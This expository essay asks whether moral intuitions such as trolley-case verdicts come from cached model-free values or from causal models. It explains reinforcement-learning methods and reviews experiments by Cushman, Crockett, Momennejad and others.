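# Can moral intuitions be model-based, and would that make them more reliable?

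## Moral intuitions and the question of where they come from

A moral intuition is a moral judgment that comes to mind without awareness of the steps that led to it. For example, a person hears that a carer stole from a dying patient and immediately judges it wrong. Psychologists study how such judgments arise. Moral philosophers use them to test their theories, but disagree about whether they should. *What Are Moral Intuitions and Why Should We Care About Them?* (Allman and Woodward, 2008) contrasts Peter Singer, who has treated intuition as a store of misinformation and bias, with Frances Kamm, who comes close to requiring that an acceptable moral theory agree with intuition.

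Part of the disagreement is about psychology. On one account, gut moral judgments express values stored from past reward and punishment, so they are likely to mislead when a new case differs from the old ones. On a rival account, at least some of them come from causal models, which are unconscious representations of what leads to what. A person can use these models to predict the results of an act that nobody has tried. People may rely on something similar when they can tell at once whether a sentence is grammatical, or which way is home.

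### What counts as a moral intuition

Allman and Woodward adopt the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's description of moral intuition as "the sudden appearance in consciousness of moral judgment", together with a feeling of good or bad and without any awareness of searching, weighing evidence or inferring. *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) illustrates the idea with Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college who decide to sleep together once while travelling. They use two forms of contraception, keep the night secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people who hear the story immediately call it wrong and only then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding or emotional damage, then remember that the pair used contraception and came to no emotional harm. Many end up saying that they can't explain why it is wrong but just know that it is. Haidt calls this state moral dumbfounding.

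An intuition in this sense differs from an emotion because its content is that an act is wrong or permissible. A medical student may feel horror at a first dissection without thinking that anyone has done wrong. In practice the two usually occur together. Haidt counts moral emotions among moral intuitions, and reports a study he ran with Koller and Dias on offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. How much witnessing an act would bother the American and Brazilian participants predicted their verdicts better than did their beliefs about whether it harmed anyone. Kamm insists that the responses she works with are judgments of permissibility and not emotions. Allman and Woodward doubt that anyone can separate the two so cleanly, because brain regions that process emotion help produce many typical moral intuitions, though they add that emotion can improve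 a judgment as well as distort it.

Haidt calls intuition a kind of cognition but not a kind of reasoning, and by reasoning he means a process with steps, at least a few of them conscious. Intuition therefore differs from reasoning in awareness, and it may still involve complex steps that the person doesn't notice. Allman and Woodward retell the case of an experienced neonatal nurse who noticed that a premature baby "just looked funny". The baby was in the early stage of a sepsis infection that would probably have killed her without immediate treatment. A novice nurse had seen several of the same signs but had not put them together. The philosopher Peter Railton goes further in *Moral Learning* (2017). He compares moral intuitions to a native speaker's sense that a sentence is odd, and takes both to be the conscious summary of a complex model that the person cannot inspect.

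Intuitions also differ from beliefs that people hold out of habit. A man whose parents taught him that gambling is wrong may repeat that verdict all his life without considering any particular bet. An intuition is a response to a case, which may be new to the person, as Julie and Mark's is for nearly everyone who hears it. The distinction is less clear if intuitions express stored values, because then something very like habit supplies the verdict even when the case is new. Whether intuitions do express stored values is the point in dispute.

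### Three trolley cases

The philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson introduced a family of imaginary emergencies, and much of the argument about where moral intuitions come from concerns these cases, especially three of them.

In Switch, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers on the track ahead. A bystander can push a lever that sends it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one worker instead. Most people say the bystander should push the lever.

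In Footbridge, the trolley threatens the same five people, and the bystander stands on a bridge over the track next to a very large man. Pushing the man off would kill him, but his body would stop the trolley. People usually judge that the bystander should not push him.

In Loop, the lever sends the trolley onto a side loop that rejoins the main track just before the five workers. A large worker is standing on the loop, and the five survive only because the trolley hits him and stops. Most people approve of using the lever, much as they do in Switch.

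Every case trades one life for five, so something else must explain the difference in verdicts. Switch and Footbridge differ in two ways. The death in Switch is a side effect of saving the five, while in Footbridge it is the means of saving them. Footbridge also requires the bystander to use his own physical force against the victim. Loop separates these features, since the victim's body stops the trolley but nobody pushes him. Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, observes that very few people who give the usual verdicts offer any coherent ground for distinguishing Switch from Footbridge, which makes the pair another instance of dumbfounding.

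The phrase "most people" needs some care. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers to all three cases from 70,000 visitors to a website. Averaged over the countries, 81% accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72% accepted it in Loop, and 51% were willing to push in Footbridge. The participants had chosen to take part, and about a third were young, college-educated men, so these percentages may not hold for whole populations. Awad and colleagues also cite data in which acceptance of Footbridge-type sacrifices has risen over recent decades. The ranking of the cases is more reliable than the percentages because it was the same in all 42 countries. Acceptance fell by 9 points from Switch to Loop and by 21 from Loop to Footbridge, which suggests that the push matters more than the use of a person as a means. This inference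 is somewhat uncertain because many people find it hard to decide whether the death in Loop is intended or merely foreseen.

### Fast responses, slow reasoning and two kinds of verdict

Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, explains the gap between Switch and Footbridge with a dual-process theory, which divides thinking into fast, automatic responses and slow, controlled reasoning. In 2001 Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered moral dilemmas. As Railton summarises the results, dilemmas like Footbridge brought relatively more activity in regions linked to emotion, while dilemmas with more indirect harm, like Switch, brought relatively more in regions linked to working memory and controlled thought. Greene thinks the idea of pushing a man to his death triggers a strong negative response, which usually outweighs the slower thought that it is better to save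 more lives. Pulling the lever triggers no comparable response, so the slower thought prevails. Later experiments supported this theory. For instance, giving people a second mental task interfered selectively with judgments that weigh costs against benefits.

Greene treats the fast response as one input to the verdict, and a person can decide against it. But nobody can make the horror of pushing go away by deciding to. Greene compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The settings may reflect a great deal of experience and may change over the years, but when taking a picture, the photographer has to use them as they are or switch to manual.

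Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of acts depends only on their consequences. Utilitarianism, its best-known version, judges consequences by their effects on well-being and counts everyone's well-being equally. If the push in Footbridge saves five people, kills one and affects nothing else, a utilitarian has to approve of it. A deontological judgment is a judgment that an act is wrong in itself, even when it would have the best results. Theories that allow such judgments, most notably Kant's, are called deontological, and they typically include duties to help people as well as duties not to harm them.

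Psychologists often call the refusal to push "deontological" and the willingness to push "utilitarian". Railton is right to avoid both labels, because they describe a verdict and may not describe the thinking that led to it. Someone might refuse because he doubts that a human body could stop a trolley, which is a worry about consequences. Someone else might agree to push because he feels little at the thought of killing, even though he has no special concern for the five.

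### Why philosophers treat intuitions as evidence

Few philosophers think we can derive moral principles from self-evident premises the way mathematicians derive theorems. The common alternative is reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls named in 1971 but that is much older in practice. Knight (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, describes the basic idea as bringing general principles and particular judgments into accord by revising either or both. Suppose a woman accepts the principle that lying is always wrong, but also judges that it would be right to lie to a would-be murderer about where his victim is hiding. Since these conflict, she may weaken the principle to allow lies that save a life, or she may give up the judgment. She then tests the result on further cases, making revisions until her principles and judgments fit together.

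Judgments about cases thus play a role similar to observations in science. A conflict with one of them counts against a principle but doesn't refute it, because scientists may also reject an observation. Kamm describes her method in similar terms. She starts with responses to cases, many of them hypothetical, and builds general principles from "these data". Responses to Footbridge are standard data against utilitarianism. Robert Nozick added the case of a monster that gets more happiness from eating a person than the person would get from a whole life. The utilitarian principle seems to favour feeding the monster, which nearly everybody finds abhorrent, and many philosophers conclude that the principle is false. Greene suspects that gut reactions like this have done more damage to consequentialism than any abstract argument.

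Carl Knight's entry on reflective equilibrium in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a permissive view, on which any opinion may count, and Rawls's stricter view, which admits only considered judgments. Rawls wanted to exclude judgments that people make in fear or anger, with little confidence, or with something to gain. The verdict in Footbridge easily qualifies as a considered judgment, because people give it calmly, about strangers, with nothing at stake, and many are sure of it. But Rawls's conditions concern the circumstances in which a person judges, so they don't test whether the underlying process was suited to the case.

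Rettig (2017) dissents, holding in *Reflective Equilibrium* that the method does not use intuitions at all. He takes ethical intuitions to be beliefs that a person does not infer from other beliefs, and denies that considered judgments are of this kind. He may be right about many judgments, but it is harder to see how he could be right about Footbridge. People who reflect on that case at length still tend to find no reason that satisfies them, and are left largely with the intuition they started with.

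### What hangs on the source

The case of Julie and Mark shows how much the source of an intuition can matter. Haidt explained the usual verdict by evolution. Early humans evolved an automatic disgust at incest because it endangered their offspring, and people still feel that disgust even when contraception has removed the danger. Railton answered that the siblings took a reckless gamble with their relationship, and that the story only reports that it turned out well. People who condemn them may be responding to a risk that they grasp but cannot put into words. Both explanations fit the verdict and people's struggle to defend it. The verdict carries little weight in this case if Haidt's explanation is correct, but it is sound advice if Railton's is.

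The current dispute draws on research into learning. In 2013 the psychologists Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett independently proposed that the two sides of dual-process theory correspond to two ways of learning what to do. Model-free learning attaches a value to an act in a situation, based on the rewards and punishments that followed it. The learner keeps only this cached value, a stored number or feeling with no record of why the act was good or bad. Model-based evaluation uses a causal model to predict an act's results and then evaluates them. Greene had once suspected that an inborn moral alarm was behind the verdict in Footbridge, but he came to give learning the larger role and associated intuition with the model-free kind. In a footnote he allowed that some moral intuitions may be model-based. In *The affective dog and its rational tale*, Railton (2014) attacked the view of intuitions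 as push-button responses. He drew on research that presents the affective system, the part of the mind that produces feelings of good and bad, as a flexible learner. Three years later he went further than Greene and argued that many moral intuitions are the output of models of people, acts and results.

The footbridge case shows why the source of an intuition matters. If the reluctance to push is a cached value, built up from a lifetime in which shoving people led to injury, tears and punishment, then it doesn't reflect the fact that this push would save five lives. The feeling is a good guide to shoving in general but weak evidence about this shove, and philosophers who cite it against utilitarianism are relying on a reaction formed in different situations. But if the reluctance comes from a model that represents the five survivors, the dead man and the kind of person who could bring himself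 to push, it already takes those facts into account. A utilitarian could still reject the verdict, but not on the grounds that it ignores the five lives.

Three questions follow. The first is whether any moral intuitions are model-based and, if so, how many of the familiar ones are. Experiments can help answer this, though a quick judgment looks much the same to an observer whichever process produced it.

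Another question is whether model-based intuitions would avoid the limits of cached values. Greene objects that learned intuitions may come from past cases that differ in relevant ways from the present one, and from rewards and punishments that may not have tracked what is in fact valuable. A causal model might handle an unfamiliar case and still be wrong about what is worth wanting. Greene doubted that a model would help much if the person using it could not consciously correct it.

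The last question is what would follow for ethics if some intuitions did escape. Haidt was careful to present his theory as a description of how people judge, not how they ought to, and moving from one to the other requires an argument. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, a reply to Railton and to Allman and Woodward, accepts that moral intuitions come from surprisingly sophisticated learning, but concludes that philosophers must still give reasons for trusting an intuition before they rest an argument on it.

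## Model-free and model-based learning

Cushman and Crockett took their two kinds of learning from reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science that studies how an animal, person or program can learn what to do from reward and punishment. The two kinds are defined only by what the learner stores and how it uses this to evaluate an act, not by consciousness or emotion. A quick, wordless judgment could therefore come from either kind.

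### States, acts, rewards and values

A state is the situation the learner is in, such as being in a particular room in a maze or standing behind someone at the top of a staircase. In each state the learner can choose between several acts. A reward is a number that measures how good or bad the immediate result of an act is for the learner, and punishments are negative rewards. The same event can bring different rewards at different times. For example, food is worth a lot to a rat when it is hungry and nothing when it is full.

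The value of an act is the total reward the learner can expect from that point on, which can differ greatly from the immediate reward. An evening of revision is dull, but it may have a high value because it helps a student pass an exam. The value of act *a* in state *s* is usually written Q(s, a). It depends on both the state and the act because the same movement can be good in one situation and bad in another. Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, contrasts pushing a door, which has usually turned out well, with pushing a person, which has usually turned out badly.

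### How a cached value forms

A model-free learner starts with some value for an act, often zero, and corrects it after each try. The simplest rule for doing so is:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here Q is the stored value and r is the reward that just followed the act. The arrow means that the learner replaces the old Q with the value of the right-hand side. The prediction error, r − Q, is the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the error that the learner corrects each time.

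Suppose that pushing someone always leads to an injury, worth −10, and that the learner's cached value for pushing starts at 0, with a learning rate of 0.2. The first push gives an error of −10. The learner corrects a fifth of it, so the cached value falls to −2. The second push gives an error of −8, and the value falls to −3.6. The gap shrinks by a fifth with each push, so after ten pushes the cached value is about −8.93.

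Now suppose the next push knocks someone out of the path of a car, and the result, bruises included, is worth +4. The error is 12.93, and the cached value rises by a fifth of that, 2.59, to only about −6.34. If every later push turns out just as well, the value climbs through −4.27, −2.62, −1.29 and −0.24, and turns positive, at +0.61, only on the sixth new trial. Until then, a learner that valued doing nothing at 0 would prefer not to push.

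A higher learning rate would shorten the delay. At 0.5, the value turns positive on the second good push. But the learner would also overreact to flukes, because the rule updates the value in the same way whether a good outcome reflects a lasting change or an accident. A single lucky push after ten injuries would raise the value from −9.99 to −3.00, even if the next push hurt somebody again.

Ten scoldings of the right severity would have produced the same value of −8.93, because a cached value doesn't record what caused it. If somebody tells a purely model-free learner that this push will save a life, the value doesn't change, because the learner stores nothing that corresponds to that information. The value stays the same until a push actually turns out well.

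Many acts pay off only after several more acts, so the immediate reward is a poor guide to them. The temporal-difference form of the rule deals with this:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the state that the act leads to, and a′ is the act that the learner chooses there. Q(s′, a′) is the value the learner has already stored for that choice. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. In effect, the learner treats reaching a state with good prospects as a reward in itself.

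Greene illustrates the process with a rat in a maze. The rat turns left out of a blue room into a red one, then turns right out of the red room and finds cheese. Suppose the cheese is worth 10, the learning rate is 0.2, and γ is 1, so that delay doesn't matter. On the first run the right turn acquires a value of 2. The left turn stays at 0, because no act in the red room had any value yet when the rat arrived there. On the second run the left turn leads to a room where the best act already has a value of 2, so the left turn's value rises to 0.4. After many runs both values are close to 10. The rat will then hurry through the maze, guided at each door by a feeling about which way to turn, without representing the cheese or how the rooms connect.

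Brain recordings fit this account. Wolfram Schultz and others recorded from dopamine neurons in macaques that received juice after a visual cue. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. Once the cue reliably predicted the juice, they fired at the cue instead, which is how a temporal-difference prediction error should behave. These signals are weaker evidence for model-free learning than they may seem, because a learner can also use prediction errors to build a causal model, by correcting its estimates of what follows what.

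### Looking ahead with a causal model

A model-based learner computes the value of an act when it needs it:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that act *a* in state *s* leads to the result s′, and V(s′) is how good that result is. The learner multiplies the two for each possible result and adds up the products (Σ). If a result opens up further choices, V(s′) has to include what the learner can gain from them, so the learner applies the same rule from s′ and then from the states beyond it. Crockett describes this as a search through a decision tree, whose branches are the possible acts and their results.

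In the push example, a model-based learner that has seen the same ten injuries may conclude that a push is certain to cause injury, and so value pushing at −10. Somebody then tells it that this push will knock a person out of the way of a car. The learner replaces the injury with the rescue, which has a probability of 1 and a value of +4, so the value of pushing becomes +4 without any new trials.

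How quickly this change happens depends on whether the learner accepts the news. If it thinks there is a 70% chance of a rescue and a 30% chance of another injury, the act's expected value is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−10) = −0.2, and it will refrain. A model-based learner can thus give the same verdict as a model-free one. To tell them apart, researchers have to change something and see whether the learner values the act differently.

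They can do this in two ways. In outcome revaluation, the act leads to the same result as before, but the result has become better or worse. In transition revaluation, the act now leads to a different result, as the push does in the example. A model-based learner adjusts to either change as soon as it learns of it, while a model-free learner adjusts only after trying the act again, usually several times.

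### The rat that no longer wants food

Psychologists have long tested rats with devaluation, a form of outcome revaluation. Greene quotes Cushman's description of the procedure. Experimenters keep a rat on a restricted diet and train it to press a lever for food. They then take it out of the apparatus, let it eat until it loses interest in food, and immediately put it back. Under some conditions the rat starts pressing the lever again, although it no longer wants the food.

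A cached value would produce this behavior. Training attached a high value to pressing the lever in that box, and a full stomach doesn't change that value. If the rat pressed because it expected food, it should have stopped. The first presses after its return matter most, because a rat that keeps pressing and getting unwanted food could lower the cached value through model-free learning. Under other conditions, rats behave as though they connect the lever with food, which suggests that they can learn in both ways.

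Greene, citing 1981 experiments by Adams and Dickinson, describes rats whose food begins to make them ill a few hours after they eat it. A rat with a long-established habit of eating the food may need several bouts of nausea before it stops. A rat with little training adjusts sooner, which Greene takes to show that its choices are still largely model-based.

The update rule cannot explain this effect by itself. In the push example, the cached value is −8.93 after ten injuries and almost exactly −10 after a hundred, but in both cases it turns positive on the sixth good push. Once a cached value has settled, more training barely changes it. Long training must therefore change something else, most plausibly which of the two processes controls behaviour. A habit, in this sense, is a cached value that controls behaviour in place of a model, which the person may still have. This is one reason to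 be cautious about inferring from a single inflexible response that a person has no causal model of the situation.

### What each method costs

Model-free choice takes little computation. If three acts are available, the learner compares three stored numbers and picks the act with the highest, however long the chain of events that follows. A model-based learner that looks ten steps ahead, with three acts available at each step, faces 59,049 possible sequences. It also has to store a model of where each step leads. Crockett notes that a full search becomes unmanageable when the decision tree has many branches, so a real planner must stop early or ignore some of them.

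Greene points out that looking ahead also creates chances for error, at each step in building, storing and searching a model. If a planner predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets a ten-step sequence entirely right only about 60% of the time. In a stable and familiar world, where cached values are already accurate, planning may produce a worse choice than using those values, a risk Greene calls overthinking.

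A model-free learner makes errors for different reasons. It needs many trials to form a good value. After that, it goes wrong when conditions change, and may do so repeatedly, because it can discover the change only by acting. If somebody moves the cheese in Greene's maze or blocks a passage, the model-free rat may have to relearn the route while its old habits pull it the wrong way. A rat with a map can update it and take another route.

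Model-based evaluation is therefore not always more accurate than model-free learning. A feeling that sums up ten thousand past cases may be a better guide to the next ordinary case than a hasty prediction from a poor model. A model has the advantage in unusual cases, provided it is right about them.

### Dyna: training cached values by simulation

The two methods can also work together, as in Dyna, a family of algorithms in which a learner uses a causal model to retrain its cached values. After each real act, the learner updates the act's cached value with the model-free rule and records the result in its model. When it has time to spare, it picks a state and an act, looks up the likely result in the model, and applies the same rule as though that result had just happened. Six simulated rescues would raise the cached value of pushing from −8.93 to +0.61, just as six real ones would.

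The final choice takes as little computation as any other model-free choice, because the learner only looks up a number. But the number now reflects facts that the learner may have acquired without acting. The more the learner has simulated since the facts changed, the more up to date the number is. A Dyna learner that had to choose immediately after hearing the news would still use the old value of −8.93.

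Crockett uses Dyna to explain how people could have a cached value for pushing someone off a bridge when most have never done it. They might have learned the value by watching others, or their model-free system might have learned it from cases imagined using a causal model. Warnings from parents could work in a similar way. Crockett adds that such simulations could update gut responses to match changes in the model.

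Gershman, Markman and Otto, in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, report behavioural evidence that people revise values offline, between choices. They question the common picture of two systems competing for control, since some findings suggest that the systems are more intertwined. If so, an intuition may not be simply model-free or model-based. The feeling a person consults could be a cached value whose content came from a model.

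### The successor representation

Another intermediate method stores predictions of where the learner will end up. Peter Dayan introduced it in 1993 as the successor representation. For each state, the learner keeps a list of the other states it can expect to visit from there, and how often. Separately, it keeps a record of how rewarding each state is. It then finds the value of a state by combining the two:

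V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

R(s′) is the reward in state s′. M(s, s′) is the number of times the learner can expect to visit s′ after starting from s, with later visits counting for less if the learner discounts the future. A model-based learner would have to work out these expected visits by following the connections between states one at a time. Here the list already contains them, so the learner can find the value of s by multiplying each M(s, s′) by R(s′) and adding the results.

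Suppose that in Greene's maze the rat goes from the blue room to the red one, and from there goes right to the cheese nine times in ten and left into an empty storeroom the rest of the time. Under this method, the rat's list for the blue room gives 0.9 visits to the cheese and 0.1 to the storeroom. If the cheese is worth 10 and there is no discounting, the blue room is worth 9. When the rat has just eaten its fill, the cheese is worth 0 and the value of the blue room immediately drops to 0, so the rat passes the outcome revaluation test.

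Suppose instead that the right-hand door of the red room now leads to a bare cell, and that the rat discovers this after someone puts it directly in the red room. Its list for the red room changes, but its list for the blue room stays the same because the rat has not travelled from there since the change. The rat still values the blue room at 9, so it fails the transition revaluation test.

The stored list can also fail in a less obvious way. If someone leaves a treat worth 50 in the storeroom, a rat that plans ahead will value the blue room at 50, since it can turn left. The stored list is still based on one visit to the storeroom in ten, so it gives the blue room a value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 50, or 14. Because the list depends on the rat's old choices, it goes out of date when the rat has reason to choose differently. Researchers call this kind of test policy revaluation, where a policy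 is a learner's way of choosing in each state.

| Learner | What it stores | Outcome revaluation | Transition revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | The value of each act | Fails | Fails |
| Dyna | The value of each act, plus a model to retrain it | Passes after enough simulation | Passes after enough simulation |
| Successor representation | Where the learner will end up, and the reward there | Passes | Fails |
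| Model-based | What each act leads to, and the reward there | Passes | Passes |

A learner can build the list M with the same temporal-difference method that builds cached values. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* uses this result to explain how processes much like model-free learning could produce choices that look model-based. Passing an outcome revaluation test therefore does not show that a person uses a full causal model. The same caveat applies to the two-step task, a standard choice experiment that also tests how people adjust to changing rewards.

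The gap matters for a case like Footbridge, where pushing someone has the unusual result of saving five lives. A moral intuition could adjust to every change in how good or bad results are and still overlook those five lives if it relied on a stored record of what pushing usually leads to.

### Testing people on both kinds of change

In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) tested whether people use such a list. In their first experiment, 58 people each played 20 short games. Each game had two sequences of three pictures, one of which ended in a larger reward. After the players had learned both, the experimenters showed the sequences again without the opening pictures. In eight games, they had swapped the rewards at the two ends to test outcome revaluation. In another eight, they had swapped the links between the middle and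 final pictures to test transition revaluation. They changed nothing in the remaining four. The players then rated which opening picture they preferred.

Both changes reversed the values of the opening pictures by the same amount. A model-free learner would have kept its old preference after either change, because it never went through the opening pictures again. A model-based learner would have reversed its preference equally after both changes, and a learner with only a successor representation would have reversed it only when the rewards had moved.

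The players' behaviour matched none of these exactly. Their preferences shifted more when the rewards had changed than when the links had changed (t = 2.89, p < 0.01). But they still shifted well more after a change of links than in the unchanged games (t = 9.05), where the shift was close to zero. Players also took longer to answer after a change of links. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine a successor representation with some slower, model-based planning, which they may use when the stored list is out of date.

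The second experiment addressed the possibility that the players had planned ahead in every game and simply found new links harder to learn than new rewards. After the researchers excluded people who had failed to learn the task, 88 online participants remained. They moved through the rooms of a castle to collect rewards, and faced changed rewards, changed links and a policy revaluation, in which a large new reward appeared in a room they had previously had no reason to enter. Policy revaluation involves no new links, so people who were merely slow to learn links should have handled it well.

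Participants handled policy revaluation about as badly as a change of links. The odds that a participant switched to the better first move were about 2.2 times as high after an ordinary change of rewards as after a change of links, and about 1.9 times as high as after policy revaluation. This is good evidence for the successor representation, because the sceptic's explanation predicts that people would do well after policy revaluation.

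A more recent experiment weakens the case. Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, gave 520 people who drink alcohol a longer task based on the same principle. As in the earlier experiment, the 130 low-risk drinkers who searched a virtual apartment for hidden cash adapted much better to changes of reward than to changes of links. After a change of links, they did no better than chance switching would explain. But they handled policy revaluation as well as ordinary changes of reward, which the standard successor representation does not predict. Someone who learns links slowly, as the sceptic proposes, would show the same pattern.

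Musial and colleagues still prefer a version of the successor representation. They suggest that people formed their list during the first few trials, when the task forced them to try every path, so the list included places they later avoided. This version fitted the choices somewhat better than the slow learner. Participants also answered faster after a change of links than after a change of rewards. Laborious planning would not easily explain this difference, but Momennejad and colleagues had found the reverse. Musial and colleagues proposed their explanation after seeing the results, and they accept that their data cannot rule out a model-based learner that picks up new rewards faster than new links.

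## The case that moral intuitions are cached values

None of the experiments described so far involved moral judgment. Cushman applied the ideas behind them to morality in 2013, starting from a weakness in dual-process theory. Most psychologists agreed that two processes conflict in Footbridge and usually described them as emotion and reason, but Cushman argued that this description fits neither process.

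Knowing that five is more than one wouldn't lead anyone to push unless five deaths also mattered more to them than one, so the supposedly unemotional thinking that favours pushing already involves feeling. The feeling against pushing, meanwhile, depends on a lot of information. It varies with whether the bystander uses his own force on the victim and whether the death is a means or a side effect, and people have to work out both from the story before they can react to them.

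Cushman instead divided the processes by what they assign value to. One assigns value to the act (hitting someone) and the other to the result (a broken nose). A woman who won't deceive George because lying is wrong is valuing the act, but if she refuses because the lie will eventually hurt him, she is valuing a result. Both processes involve feeling and information. Valuing acts corresponds to model-free learning, and valuing results to model-based evaluation.

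### How pushing could acquire its value

Most people have pushed someone in a playground or watched it happen in a film, and it usually ended in tears or punishment. Cushman proposes that pushing a person therefore has a negative cached value. Flipping a switch has no such history. Model-based evaluation compares one death with five in both Switch and Footbridge, and favours acting. This conflicts with a cached value only in Footbridge, which would explain why Footbridge feels like a dilemma.

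Model-based evaluation doesn't have to favour saving the five. Cushman notes that someone might accurately predict the results of pushing and still refuse, because they care more about the law or their reputation than about strangers' lives.

People can form cached values without acting themselves. In experiments on fear, people who have only watched someone else receive a shock after a signal, or have only heard about it, sweat when they see the signal. The evidence that people learn the value of acts this way is weaker, because the brain's prediction-error signals appear to be smaller when people watch than when they act.

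Cushman used the same idea to explain why people usually judge it worse to poison someone than to withhold an antidote. When punishment follows an act, the brain's habit circuits store a negative value for acting but little about the value of refraining. Letting someone die would then trigger no strong cached value, so people would have to think ahead to condemn it fully. In a brain-imaging study by Cushman and others, activity in regions that support controlled thought increased with people's condemnation of harmful omissions, but not with their condemnation of harmful acts.

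Moral dumbfounding also fits this account. People may condemn Julie and Mark because of a value attached to incest, then defend the verdict by looking for bad results that the story rules out. However, Cushman doubts that people learn this aversion from reward and punishment. There is evidence that it comes partly from an evolved mechanism that responds to growing up in the same household. Since a value attached to an act may be inborn, showing that people have one does not show that they learned it.

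### Crockett's third system

Crockett divides moral judgment much as Cushman does but adds a Pavlovian system, named after the physiologist Ivan Pavlov. This system makes people approach what they expect to be good, and withdraw or hold still when they expect something bad. Experience can change what they expect but not how they react. Holding still is usually sensible when some of the available acts might end badly, but it can also stop a person from acting when action is needed.

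Crockett illustrates the theory with a variant of Footbridge in which the bystander flips a switch that opens a trapdoor under the large man. He falls onto the track and his body stops the trolley. More people accept this than accept pushing him, although the results are the same and the bystander uses him as a means in both cases. Pushing people has led to bad outcomes more often in the past than flipping switches has. It also brings more vivid expectations of screams and blood, which may trigger a stronger reflex to hold still.

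In models of this kind, each system gives the act a value. The values add up to a total, V, and a softmax function turns this total into a probability of acting. If doing nothing is worth 0, the function is:

P(act) = 1 / (1 + e^(−V))

Suppose both acts have a model-based value of +2 because each saves four lives overall. Pushing also has a cached value of −1.5 and a Pavlovian value of −1.5, for a total of −1. The trapdoor has no cached value and a Pavlovian value of −1, for a total of +1. The person would push 27% of the time and open the trapdoor 73% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how people could represent the results of both acts equally well and still judge the acts differently.

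Crockett cites several medical and laboratory findings in support. Patients with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, a region that seems to combine model-based and model-free values, are more willing to accept harms like the push. Stress shifts control from planning to habit and also makes people less willing to sacrifice one person for several. A drug that enhances serotonin, which researchers have linked to Pavlovian expectations of harm, similarly reduces this willingness. These findings are consistent with her theory, but they don't show that the relevant values came from past reward and punishment. Greene's older theory also predicts that damage to regions that process emotion would make people more willing to push.

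### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

A harm is a means if the plan depends on it, and a side effect if the agent foresees it but the plan would work without it. The trapdoor plan depends on the man's body hitting the trolley, whereas in Switch the five would survive even if the sidetrack were empty. According to the doctrine of double effect, a long-standing principle in moral philosophy, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect even when causing it as a means would be wrong, provided the good result is large enough.

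Cushman estimates that this distinction explains about half of the difference between people's verdicts on Footbridge and Switch. The survey by Awad and colleagues suggests a smaller share. On either estimate, an account based only on pushing is incomplete.

Cushman's explanation is that people can store values for adopting goals as well as for bodily movements. Someone making coffee adopts the subgoal of getting milk, and if this has worked out well before, the subgoal acquires a positive value. In Footbridge, the bystander has to adopt the subgoal of harming a person, which has usually led to distress and punishment, whereas in Switch he only has to adopt that of diverting a trolley.

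Crockett's explanation doesn't require a learned value for harming people on purpose. In this account, people first turn the story into a structured description of acts and results, as in John Mikhail's theory of an unconscious moral grammar. They then search this description as a decision tree. When the search reaches something awful, a Pavlovian reflex cuts it short, which Crockett calls pruning, so anything further along that branch counts for less.

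For example, suppose saving the five is worth +5 and the man's death −1, so acting should be worth +4 in either case. Suppose also that pruning halves the weight of the death and everything that depends on it. In Switch, the rescue doesn't depend on the death, so acting is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. With the trapdoor, the rescue comes after the death on the same branch, so acting is worth 0.5 × (−1 + 5) = 2. If pruning removed the branch completely, acting would be worth 5 in Switch and 0 with the trapdoor.

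Crockett's explanation predicts that people will also undervalue plans that depend on other unpleasant steps, such as losing money, even when nobody gets hurt. Cushman's predicts that the effect will depend on what has happened in the past when people set out to harm someone. Pruning could also make an intuition unreliable even when it uses a causal model. The bystander's model includes the five survivors, but pruning leads him to give them too little weight.

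### Pretend murder in the laboratory

If people attach negative values to violent acts, they should find these acts unpleasant even when they know that nobody will get hurt. *Simulating Murder* (Cushman, Gray and colleagues, 2012) tested this with 108 volunteers. One group performed five pretend attacks. They hit an actor's shin with a hammer, though he was wearing a pipe under a false trouser leg, and smashed a rubber hand with a rock. They fired a heavy replica gun in his face and drew a rubber knife across his throat. They also smacked a realistic baby doll against a table. Another group watched an experimenter do these things. A control group made similar movements for harmless purposes, such as hammering an imaginary nail or cutting a cardboard loaf.

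The researchers estimated how much participants' blood vessels had constricted, which tends to happen under threat. They divided average blood pressure by the amount of blood the heart was pumping and recorded the change from each person's resting level. Participants thought about each act for a minute beforehand, and those who were about to perform it held the weapon or tool.

| Group | Change before the act | Change after the act |
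|---|---|---|
| Performed pretend harm | 75 | 47 |
| Watched pretend harm | 34 | 10 |
| Made harmless movements | 29 | −28 |

Constriction was greater among people who performed the attacks than among those who watched (z = 2.08, p < 0.05) or made harmless movements (z = 2.65, p < 0.01). The difference appeared before the first act, when constriction averaged 89.8 in people about to perform the attacks, 30.7 in those about to watch and 29.9 in those about to make harmless movements, so physical effort cannot explain it. Imagining an injured victim cannot easily explain it either, since people who watched had the same reason to imagine one.

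The result has other possible explanations. People who perform an attack may worry about how they look to the experimenter, or about what their willingness says about them, and either worry could come from a causal model. Participants who performed the attacks and those who watched also reported similar increases in bad feelings, so the two groups differed only on the physical measure. The researchers also had to leave 33 people out of the physical data because of faulty equipment, mistakes and implausible readings.

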